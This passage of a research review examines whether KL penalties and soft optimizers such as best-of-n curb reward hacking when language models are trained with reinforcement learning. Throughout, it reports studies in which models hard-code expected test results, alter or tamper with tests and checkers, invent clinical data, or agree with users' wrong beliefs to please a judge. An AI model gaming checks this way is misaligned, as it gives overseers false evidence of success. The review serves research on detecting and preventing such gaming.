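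The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the remainder. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, a policy that stays within a KL budget measured from this imitator also stays within that budget measured from the demonstrator. The chance of asking for help shrinks toward zero over time.

Nobody could run this imitator as defined. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because it might miss a plausible model that matters. They also expect a policy tied to human behaviour in this way to be only moderately better than people.

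#### Labelling the outputs that training will favour

The remaining reply is to correct the proxy where a strong optimizer will look. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, assume that experts can label a small number of outputs, and that the designer uses the labels to correct an automated judge before training against it. Designers usually label ordinary outputs of the base policy, which rarely include the ones the judge overrates. For a KL coefficient β, the loss compared with training on the true reward is at most:

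loss ≤ C · (variance of the remaining error on the labelled distribution) / (2β)

C is the largest factor by which a plausible fine-tuned policy favours any output relative to the distribution that supplied the labels. If that distribution is the base policy, C can be enormous. Envelope sampling makes C as small as possible by sampling each output in proportion to the highest probability that any plausible fine-tuned policy would give it. In practice the designer trains a policy against the uncorrected judge, samples from it, and keeps its less likely outputs more often.

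The first experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. A larger Qwen3 model judged the notes on completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true reward in place of physicians. Another GPT-5.6 model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The table shows results after 128 training updates, averaged over three seeds.

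| Policy | True reward | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Trained, labels from the base policy | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Trained, labels from envelope sampling | 0.658 | 1.0% |

Both trained policies used DPO, which includes a KL penalty. Raising the share of fabricated notes from 1.6% to 19.8% can take as little as 0.33 nats of KL divergence, so even a tight KL limit would have allowed it. Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the resulting policy was barely better than the starting policy. The comparison doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would also have prevented the damage.

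In the second experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. The base policy was wrong 3.1% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues allowed only two answers to each question, so they could calculate the effect of optimizing against the judge without training a model. Optimization raised the error rate to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% with 256 labels from the base policy, but fell to 2.1% with 256 labels from envelope sampling. Collecting all 116 possible labels took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base policy.

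These experiments use recent models to test one premise of the case against KL regularization, that a KL-regularized optimizer amplifies rare outputs that the proxy overrates. They do not measure whether the proxy's errors have heavy tails. The designers of the second experiment told the judge to favour agreement, so its errors were large by construction. Envelope sampling assumes that the judge's score is never too far from the true reward, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say a designer typically cannot verify. If the errors were heavy-tailed, that assumption would be false for the outputs that matter most.

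## What happened when reasoning models were trained without a KL penalty?

From 2025 onward, many developers of reasoning models removed the KL penalty because it held back accuracy and they thought a program that checks answers would be hard to game. Their models do exploit checks that have loopholes. But the few coding studies that tried a KL penalty don't show that it would have been a good remedy. Weak penalties failed to stop the gaming, and a strong one stopped it mostly by preventing the model from learning.

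### Why developers saw the penalty as a cost

In RLVR, a program computes the reward. It compares the model's final answer with the known one on a mathematics problem, and runs the model's code against tests on a coding problem. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The model writes out its reasoning first, often for thousands of tokens, but the reward depends only on the final answer or code.

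In RLHF, the KL penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model scores reliably. That protection is unnecessary if a program can judge any text correctly. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) made an early version of this argument. It dropped the penalty when the reward was the ground truth, and performance rose steadily. With a learned reward model, performance rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below the baseline. A KL penalty did not solve this problem, because a strong one blocked learning and a weak one let performance drop.

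Developers had another reason to avoid PPO's version of the KL penalty when training models to write long reasoning. PPO, as used in RLHF, subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, explains that these penalties add up over an answer, which may discourage the model from writing longer ones. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), instead includes a KL term in the training loss.

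If a model's reasoning differs from the base policy's by an average of 0.01 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, the divergence for the whole answer is 100 nats. At a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty cancels the entire reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the base policy produces a hack once in a million answers, a model needs to diverge by only 13.8 nats to produce it every time, for a penalty of 0.14. A KL penalty can therefore penalize long, honest reasoning more than a short hack.

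DeepSeek kept the KL term in GRPO but loosened it by periodically making the current policy the new reference policy, because thousands of training steps can take a policy far from its starting point. In theory, these resets have the same effect as a weaker penalty.

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty, arguing briefly that a model learning long reasoning can move far from its initial version, so the restriction is unnecessary. The researchers also preferred a rule-based reward because policies tend to hack reward models. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek's method had reached 47% from the same starting model, with twice as many training steps. The paper reports the score rising from 30% to 50% as DAPO's techniques are added one at a time, but its table has no row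 for the KL penalty. The result shows that training can succeed without the penalty, but not how much removing it contributed.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the loss, with a KL penalty in the reward, and with neither. Training with neither was the most stable and gave the highest average accuracy and the longest answers, although they report these results only as curves. They also wrote that their minimal reward, which checks only the answer, "leaves no room for potential reward hacking."

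The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an ablation in which researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a KL coefficient of 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint with either the same coefficient or none. With the penalty, the policy was pulled back toward the original model. Its KL divergence from that model dropped rapidly toward zero, and its AIME accuracy improved little from then on. The researchers set the coefficient to zero for every model they released.

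Smaller comparisons found similar results. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a KL coefficient of 0.0001 beat 0.001. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), a coefficient of 1.0 made training steadier but lowered accuracy on competition mathematics. That paper also notes that the penalty requires keeping a second full copy of the model in memory.

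*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo as successful without the KL penalty, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL as successful with it. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. By 2026, researchers could adopt a penalty-free method without comment, as *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) does with DAPO.

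Published arguments against the KL penalty include few numbers. Some of the clearest come from the school mathematics experiment described earlier, where the penalty lowered accuracy by about eight points for Ackermann and colleagues' smaller model and by half a point for their larger one. All these ablations measured accuracy on problems with fairly reliable checks, so they could show how much accuracy the penalty took away but not whether it prevented specification gaming.

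### Checks that a model can fool

Even in mathematics, where a correct final answer is hard to fake, other parts of the training setup can create loopholes. The Skywork researchers cut off answers that ran past a length limit. In one experiment they left those answers out of the learning signal, so the model was not penalized for failing to finish. Accuracy on finished answers rose, but the model left more and more answers unfinished and its overall accuracy fell. The researchers thought this looked like a form of reward hacking.

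Ackermann and colleagues trained small models with one reward for the right answer and another for the right format. Without regularization, the smallest model optimized mainly for format and solved fewer problems than it could have. On a harder set of problems with only one reward, a model trained without a penalty kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, while its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. They also call this reward hacking, which stretches the term, since the rewarded answers were correct.

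Coding tests leave much more room for specification gaming. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests for the fixes. It counts a task as hackable if the tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the correct one. Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as the attacker, found such patches for 28 tasks. Public submissions passed those tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty, though most of that gap reflects how easy the tasks were to pass at all. Repairing the tests is also difficult, as 61.9% of the new tests that language models wrote for the hackable tasks rejected the correct patch.

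In *Kevin* (2025), models trained to write fast code for graphics processors learned to exploit such loopholes. A small model often copied or called the reference implementation instead of writing its own. The researchers switched to a stronger starting model, which could earn more reward legitimately, but it still left the hard parts of some tasks to the existing library. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used the library's functions.

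*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites other researchers' reports of code models that hard-coded the expected test results, altered the test cases or bypassed the program that evaluated their code. These cases show that models exploit faulty checks, but they do not show whether a KL penalty would have prevented it.

### KL penalties on tasks with a known loophole

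In theory, the penalty should do little when a hack and an honest solution both pass the tests. The optimal KL-regularized policy reweights the base policy's outputs by reward alone, so, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out, two answers with the same reward keep the same relative odds at any penalty strength. The share of hacks among passing answers to a given problem is therefore the same as under the base policy.

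The share of hacks pooled over many problems can still rise when the odds of hacking versus solving honestly stay the same within each problem, because training makes the policy pass hard problems more often. Suppose the base policy solves an easy problem honestly 20% of the time and hacks it 2% of the time, while it solves a hard problem honestly 0.1% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time. Across both problems, 13% of its passing answers are hacks. With almost no penalty, the ideal policy passes every time on both, and hacks make up 9% of its answers to the easy problem and 91% of its answers to the hard one, or 50% overall. In the paper's own environment, this effect alone added 0.057 to the pooled share.

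A stronger penalty limits this growth only by keeping the policy from passing, whether honestly or not. Real training also differs from the ideal because one network answers every problem, so a trick it learns on one can spread to others.

The most direct test is in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), where researchers used GRPO to train a model against an exploitable grader. The untrained model never hacked. Without regularization, the trained model exploited the grader reliably once it had discovered how, and hacked in 49.8% of answers under one of four prompt prefixes. A sufficiently strong KL penalty reduced hacking to 0.0% under all four, but the penalized model gained very little from training. Its accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's, at 39% to 42% compared with 37% to 43%.

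A regularizer designed by the same researchers also reduced hacking to almost zero and kept most of the accuracy gains. It is also a KL term, but it penalizes outputs that the initial model's default persona (its usual way of responding) would rarely produce. The behavior a policy is kept close to may therefore matter as much as how close it is kept, though this is a single result from the regularizer's designers.

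*Right in the Right Way* (2026) found that weak KL penalties did not prevent hacking. The researchers trained a model to imitate demonstrations, then applied RLVR with a KL penalty for diverging from that model. On a coding task built around countdown, a number puzzle, the hacking rate was above 96% with penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. Their own method, which combines the program's reward with human demonstrations throughout training, reduced it to 1%. They suggest that a hacked answer can reuse many of the imitation model's tokens and patterns, so even an obvious hack can have a low KL divergence.

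The size of the coefficients also explains much of this failure. If passing earns 1 and the policy can't pass any other way, the penalty at a coefficient of 0.01 outweighs the reward for a hack only if making the hack certain takes more than 100 nats of KL divergence. A hack that rare would almost never turn up in training. The experiment is good evidence that coefficients of the usual size don't prevent hacking, but it didn't include one large enough to show how preventing hacking would affect performance on the same task.

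Ackermann and colleagues found a more favourable case, described earlier, in which a KL penalty kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model from fooling a language-model judge. The penalty helped the 0.5-billion-parameter model only slightly, with 24.2% accuracy compared with 20.7% without it (standard deviations of 1.7 and 3.8 points). The favourable result may depend on the judge. An easily confused judge overrates odd text that the base policy seldom writes, and a KL penalty discourages such text. But a faulty test suite can accept a hack that looks like ordinary code, which the penalty may not discourage.

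#### Other remedies

Recontextualization changes the prompts instead of adding a KL penalty. The model writes its answers under instructions that discourage bad behaviour, and training then reinforces those answers as if they had followed more permissive instructions. Its developers compared it with KL regularization in a task where the reward model favoured lies that a weak lie detector missed. A strong enough KL penalty kept the model from learning to deceive but also limited its gains in training reward. Recontextualization prevented the deception with a smaller loss of training reward and gave the highest true reward. The task did not test RLVR, because the training reward came from a learned model rather than a program. The developers' coding experiment, where one of three visible tests was always wrong, used best-of-n sampling followed by imitation, so it offers no comparison with a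 KL penalty in RLVR either.

The starting policy can matter more than the penalty. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a testbed in which a model can pass by tampering with the test files or the solution checker. When the researchers removed all hacked examples from the data the model imitated before reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout the run and the true reward reached about 0.78. Deducting reward for detected tampering also preserved honest performance. On a 7-billion-parameter model, larger deductions cut the hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one set of coding problems and from 14% to 3% on another. These deductions require a hack detector, which is easy to build when the hack always changes a file. A KL penalty needs no detector, which would be its main advantage if it worked without a large loss of ability.

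### What still restrains an unpenalized policy

Most of the algorithms that drop the KL penalty still clip each update. They stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its probability under the policy that wrote the answer passes a limit, usually 1.2. The DAPO researchers raised the limit to 1.28 because the lower one held back rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1%, for example, could rise only to 1.2% in a round.

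Clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how much it changes in total, because the comparison starts afresh with every batch of answers. If a token's probability grew 1.28 times per batch, it could rise from one in a million to 50% in about 53 batches. At 1.2 times, it would take about 72. Clipping has no effect if the algorithm makes a single update per batch, since the old and new probabilities are still equal when it calculates the update. Hu and colleagues trained their policy this way, while DAPO made 16 updates per batch.

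Clipping can still act as a strong regularizer in some setups. Recontextualization trains on answers that the model wrote under a different prompt, so the ratios can start far from 1 and clipping blocks some of the updates. Its developers found this effect strong enough that even swapping in random instructions could reduce gaming.

Small learning rates further slow changes to the policy. DAPO and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* both used a rate of one millionth, and Hu and colleagues lowered theirs to 0.3 millionths in a final stage. Runs are also fairly short. Hu and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model for about 1,200 steps, and some hacking studies use only a few hundred. Such short runs are a form of early stopping, whether or not the researchers intended it as a safeguard.

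The base policy limits which hacks training can find, because a hack can't be rewarded until the model samples it. Hu and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers per step, or nearly 10 million over 1,200 steps. If the policy had not changed during training, a hack with a base rate of one in a million would have appeared about ten times, while one with a base rate of one in a billion would probably never have appeared.

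This restraint ends once a hack appears. GRPO typically rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same problem, and *Kevin* reports that this favours hacks on problems the model can't solve. If a hack is the only passing answer in a group of 16, its rescaled reward is about 3.9, compared with 1 for each passing answer when half the group passes.

#### An experiment that would separate the causes

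Existing studies often change several of these things together. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), all the coding runs last 500 steps at a learning rate of one millionth by default. The runs that prompt the model about hacks use 16 answers per problem and no KL penalty. The runs that first train the model on synthetic documents use 32 answers per problem and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Any difference in hacking between the two sets of runs could come from the penalty, the number of answers or the documents.

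A clean test would train the same model on the same hackable task with several KL coefficients, including zero and some large enough to stop the hacking, and repeat each at more than one learning rate, run length and number of updates per batch. The task in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* would suit this. It uses LeetCode programming problems with a loophole that lets a hack earn the same reward as a correct solution. The researchers also ran ten seeds without monitoring, enough to measure variation between runs.

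The researcher would then compare penalized and unpenalized runs, including unpenalized runs stopped early, at the same rate of honest solutions. If the runs hacked equally often, the penalty would only have slowed training. The researcher would also count hacks on each problem, because a rise in the hacking rate pooled across all problems could mean that the policy had learned to pass harder problems. If hacks became a larger share of passing answers to the same problem without a penalty, but not with one, the penalty would be preventing the hack from spreading between problems, which the theory of an ideal KL-regularized policy does not cover.

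## Do these tests detect rare, severe failures?

These tests mostly do not detect rare, severe failures. Tests of soft optimizers usually have too few prompts for a rare failure to appear, and they report average true reward, which looks good when the sample contains no failures. Researchers have developed better ways to estimate rare failures, but the studies that introduced them did not compare a soft optimizer with a maximizer.

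Rare disasters were the original reason for quantilizers. MIRI's announcement gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. The density-ratio cap limits how much more likely a crash can become, but the experiments mostly measure something closer to average performance.

### What a few thousand prompts can show

If a failure occurs with probability p in each answer, the chance of seeing none in N answers is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. A test therefore needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000. Dubois and colleagues' crowd workers judged each model on 805 instructions, a sample with about an 8% chance of including such a failure.

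Gentle optimization is harder to test than strong optimization because it raises the failure rate less. Suppose the base policy fails once in a million answers, and the proxy scores those failures above all other answers. The table compares four policies on a test of 3,000 prompts with one answer each.

| Policy | Failure rate | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance that the test shows none |
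|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 99.7% |
| Best-of-16 | 1 in 62,500 | 187,000 | 95.3% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5% |
| KL-regularized, failure scores 10β above the rest | 1 in 46 | 140 | Almost 0% |

The test would almost certainly find failures from the KL-regularized policy and would probably find some from best-of-1,000. But about 95% of the time it would find none from either the base policy or best-of-16, so the two would look equally safe even though best-of-16 fails 16 times as often. Finding no failures in 3,000 answers rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000.

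Testing best-of-16 directly would also take as much generation as testing the base policy, since 187,000 answers at 16 draws each require 3 million draws. A researcher might as well look for the failure in the base policy's outputs and multiply its rate by 16. Coste and colleagues generated 12.5 million answers, enough to contain about a dozen one-in-a-million failures, but they reported average gold rewards, which so few failures would barely change.

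### A higher average and a worse expected outcome

In the stock-market example, suppose the base policy is a group of human traders who earn an average of 1 unit a day before crash losses. They cause a crash one day in a million, and each crash costs 100,000 units. Their expected loss from crashes is 0.1 units a day, which leaves a net gain of 0.9.

Now suppose best-of-16 picks the trading plan with the highest predicted profit, and the plans that cause crashes have the highest predictions. It earns 1.5 units on an ordinary day but causes 16 crashes in a million days. Its expected loss from crashes is 1.6 units a day, for a net loss of 0.1. About 95% of 3,000-day tests would include no crash and would show 50% more profit, even though best-of-16 loses money on average. In the other 5%, a single crash would lower the average by 33 units a day, about 20 times the expected loss from crashes.

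The quantilizer's guarantee holds in this example, since the expected loss from crashes rises exactly 16-fold. But best-of-16 beats the human traders only if a crash costs less than about 33,000 units, and a designer who sees only average profit can't tell whether it does.

Trained models can also have the same average reward and very different rates of bad outputs. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, DistilGPT2, to complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Because the outputs were short, the researchers could calculate exactly how likely the model was to produce a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all,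 because it directly penalizes only the outputs it samples, and it had almost stopped sampling bad ones.

Zhao and colleagues then used a second model to find low-reward outputs and trained the policy to avoid them. This made bad outputs much less likely still, yet all the methods had almost the same average reward. Their method also still did better than ordinary reinforcement learning when they added a KL penalty. The classifier gave these bad outputs low scores, so the experiment did not test specification gaming, where the proxy gives the failure a high score and training would make it more common.

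### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Most of the better estimates rely on importance sampling. The researcher samples from a different model, in which the failure is common, and corrects for the difference:

estimated failure rate = average of failure(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of output x under the model being tested, q(x) is its probability under the other model, and failure(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the tested model produces a failure with probability 0.00001 and the other model produces it with probability 0.1, each occurrence in the sample counts as 0.0001 of a failure.

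Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often a random input makes a model with one to four layers rank a particular token highest. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and then gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling did best. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating did less well, but it doesn't require finding an input that produces the rare output. All the randomness in their setup comes from the input. A soft optimizer's rare failures can also come from randomness in the output, when the same ordinary prompt leads to a hack once in many tries.

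Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied how often randomness in a model's output leads to a harmful answer. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, then used it to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also sampled 10,000 answers directly for each of 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 answers per request, the Llama model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%. A test that samples one answer per prompt could similarly miss a difference between a soft optimizer and a maximizer.

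Estimates of much lower probabilities are less precise. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained an altered copy of the model to produce the event more often, and checked their estimates on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, with 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. The effect of best-of-16 is the same size, so two such estimates could not reliably distinguish it from its base policy. More samples should help unless the altered copy rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original model does produce.

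When a search finds no failures, its estimate can be falsely reassuring. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and then gives an estimate of zero. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second model. It pauses generation at several points, copies the partial answers that seem likely to end in failure, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. Researchers can reuse the same samples if they later change the definition of failure.

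Forecasting can cover more prompts than anyone has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolated to the worst prompt in a much larger set. Their misuse forecasts from 900 prompts were within a factor of ten of the highest probability among 90,000 prompts 86% of the time. The method assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, and the forecast would have to be repeated for each optimized policy because training can change which prompts are worst.

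An estimate of the base policy's failure rate is enough to bound the failure rate of best-of-n, because best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy. A policy trained with a KL penalty has no such cap, so its failure rate has to be estimated separately.

### Averages over the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the trading example, all the crashes fall within the worst 1% of days, so they lower the CVaR at α = 1% by 10 units for the human traders and 160 for best-of-16. They lower the ordinary averages by only 0.1 and 1.6. The 150-unit difference in CVaR losses is much larger than the gain in ordinary profit.

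CVaR doesn't solve the sampling problem, though. In a 3,000-day test, it is the average of the 30 worst days, and about 95% of the time none of those days would include a crash. The researcher would need a rare-event estimate to calculate CVaR properly.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) combine a CVaR training objective with a KL-regularized reward. The policy learns from the outputs that the reward model scores lowest, which helps with failures that the reward model penalizes. A hack that the reward model overrates is among the highest-scoring outputs, so this training leaves it out. Using CVaR to measure specification gaming would require calculating it from the true reward.

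### The missing experiment

A direct test would plant severe failures at known rates and optimize a proxy that rewards them. It would have four steps:

1. Train several copies of a base policy on demonstrations that contain a planted failure, such as a command to delete a marked file, so that the copies produce it at rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.
2. Write a proxy reward that scores ordinary work correctly but scores the planted failure highest. The true reward subtracts a large cost for each failure.
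3. Optimize each copy with quantilizers, best-of-n, KL penalties at several strengths, and unpenalized reinforcement learning, saving the unpenalized policy at many points to include early stopping. Keep the unchanged copy as the imitation arm.
4. Compare the methods at equal performance on ordinary work, and report the failure rate and the expected cost.

The severity assigned to the failure isn't used in training, so the researcher could calculate the results for many severities from the same runs. A program should detect the failure, since a language-model judge could make too many mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 answer in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms in a million answers, while a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers appears only about 10 times.

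Researchers could measure the rare failures with fewer samples by using the maximizer as the unsafe model in importance sampling. If the maximizer fails half the time, 1,000 of its answers contain about 500 failures, which researchers can reweight to estimate how often a KL-regularized policy fails. Mixing in some of the tested policy's own probabilities at each token, as Angell and colleagues do, reduces the risk of missing failures that the maximizer seldom produces.

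Such an experiment could show whether best-of-n causes fewer disasters than a KL penalty at the same level of ordinary performance, as theory suggests it might.

*Wrong the Same Way* comes closest to detecting rare, severe failures. It trained a small network to answer 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one planted wrong answer for each problem. There were only 100 possible answers, so the researchers could calculate each one's exact probability throughout training. For the base policy, wrong answers made up 12.8% of passing answers, averaged over problems. An ideal KL-regularized policy would leave that share unchanged.

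Without a KL penalty, training reduced the share of planted wrong answers to 2.5% when each one passed on only one problem. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, training raised the share to an average of 16.0%, though the median of the ten runs was 11% and one run reached 56%. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points. A wrong answer becomes more likely on other problems when one problem accepts it, and less likely when problems reject it.

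*Wrong the Same Way* did not test rare, severe failures. A wrong product was no worse than any other mistake, and the planted answers were common. Its main runs also had no soft-optimization arm. An experiment on rare, severe failures should vary both the base rate of the planted failure and the number of prompts that reward it.

### When the base policy already games

The hardest version of the experiment starts with a base policy that often games the proxy. If 5% of its answers are top-scoring hacks, best-of-16 sampling returns a hack 56% of the time, and if 10% are, it returns one 81% of the time. A maximizer would hack almost always, so the soft optimizer has little advantage over it. Moya and colleagues point out that a limit on KL divergence guarantees a low hacking rate only when the base policy's own rate is low.

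A few dozen prompts are enough to reveal failures this common, but the usual comparison, between a soft optimizer and its base policy, can still hide them. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking relies only on that comparison, so it would not count a soft optimizer that games exactly as often as its base policy does. Researchers would have to report absolute failure rates and compare methods at the same rate of honest success, because gaming may account for some of the base policy's apparent skill.

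Base policies can learn gaming from the data they imitate. *Countdown-Code* held the dataset size fixed and found that having hacks as 5% of the demonstrations was enough for most of the models to start hacking during later reinforcement learning. With a higher percentage of hacks, they started sooner.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two starting points for reinforcement learning on science questions, with a language model grading the answers against a rubric. One starting model had imitated a teacher's answers written to satisfy the rubric. The other had been trained by on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's corrections to its own answers. After 600 training steps, a keyword search flagged phrases such as references to the rubric or claims about the answer's own correctness in 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second's. When the same grader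 rescored the flagged answers with instructions not to reward mere claims, the first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. The starting models may have differed in other ways, so their data may not explain the whole gap. But a KL penalty would have kept the first policy close to a model trained on answers written for the grader.

Testing this case requires base policies with several levels of contamination and a second anchor trained on clean demonstrations. Comparing a strong pull toward the contaminated policy with a weaker pull toward the clean one would separate the effects of distance and choice of anchor. Developers who reset the anchor during training also need this comparison, because a policy that has started to game before a reset becomes the new anchor.

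The results of repairing the proxy would also depend on what the base policy already does. In *Wrong the Same Way*, two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points. The paper recommends checking whether the wrong answers that a checker accepts are ones the model already gives on many prompts. That check requires knowing which answers are wrong, and the rare-event estimators likewise need a definition of the failure. If a base policy games in a way that nobody has recognized, researchers may mistake the gaming for good performance and never measure its rate.
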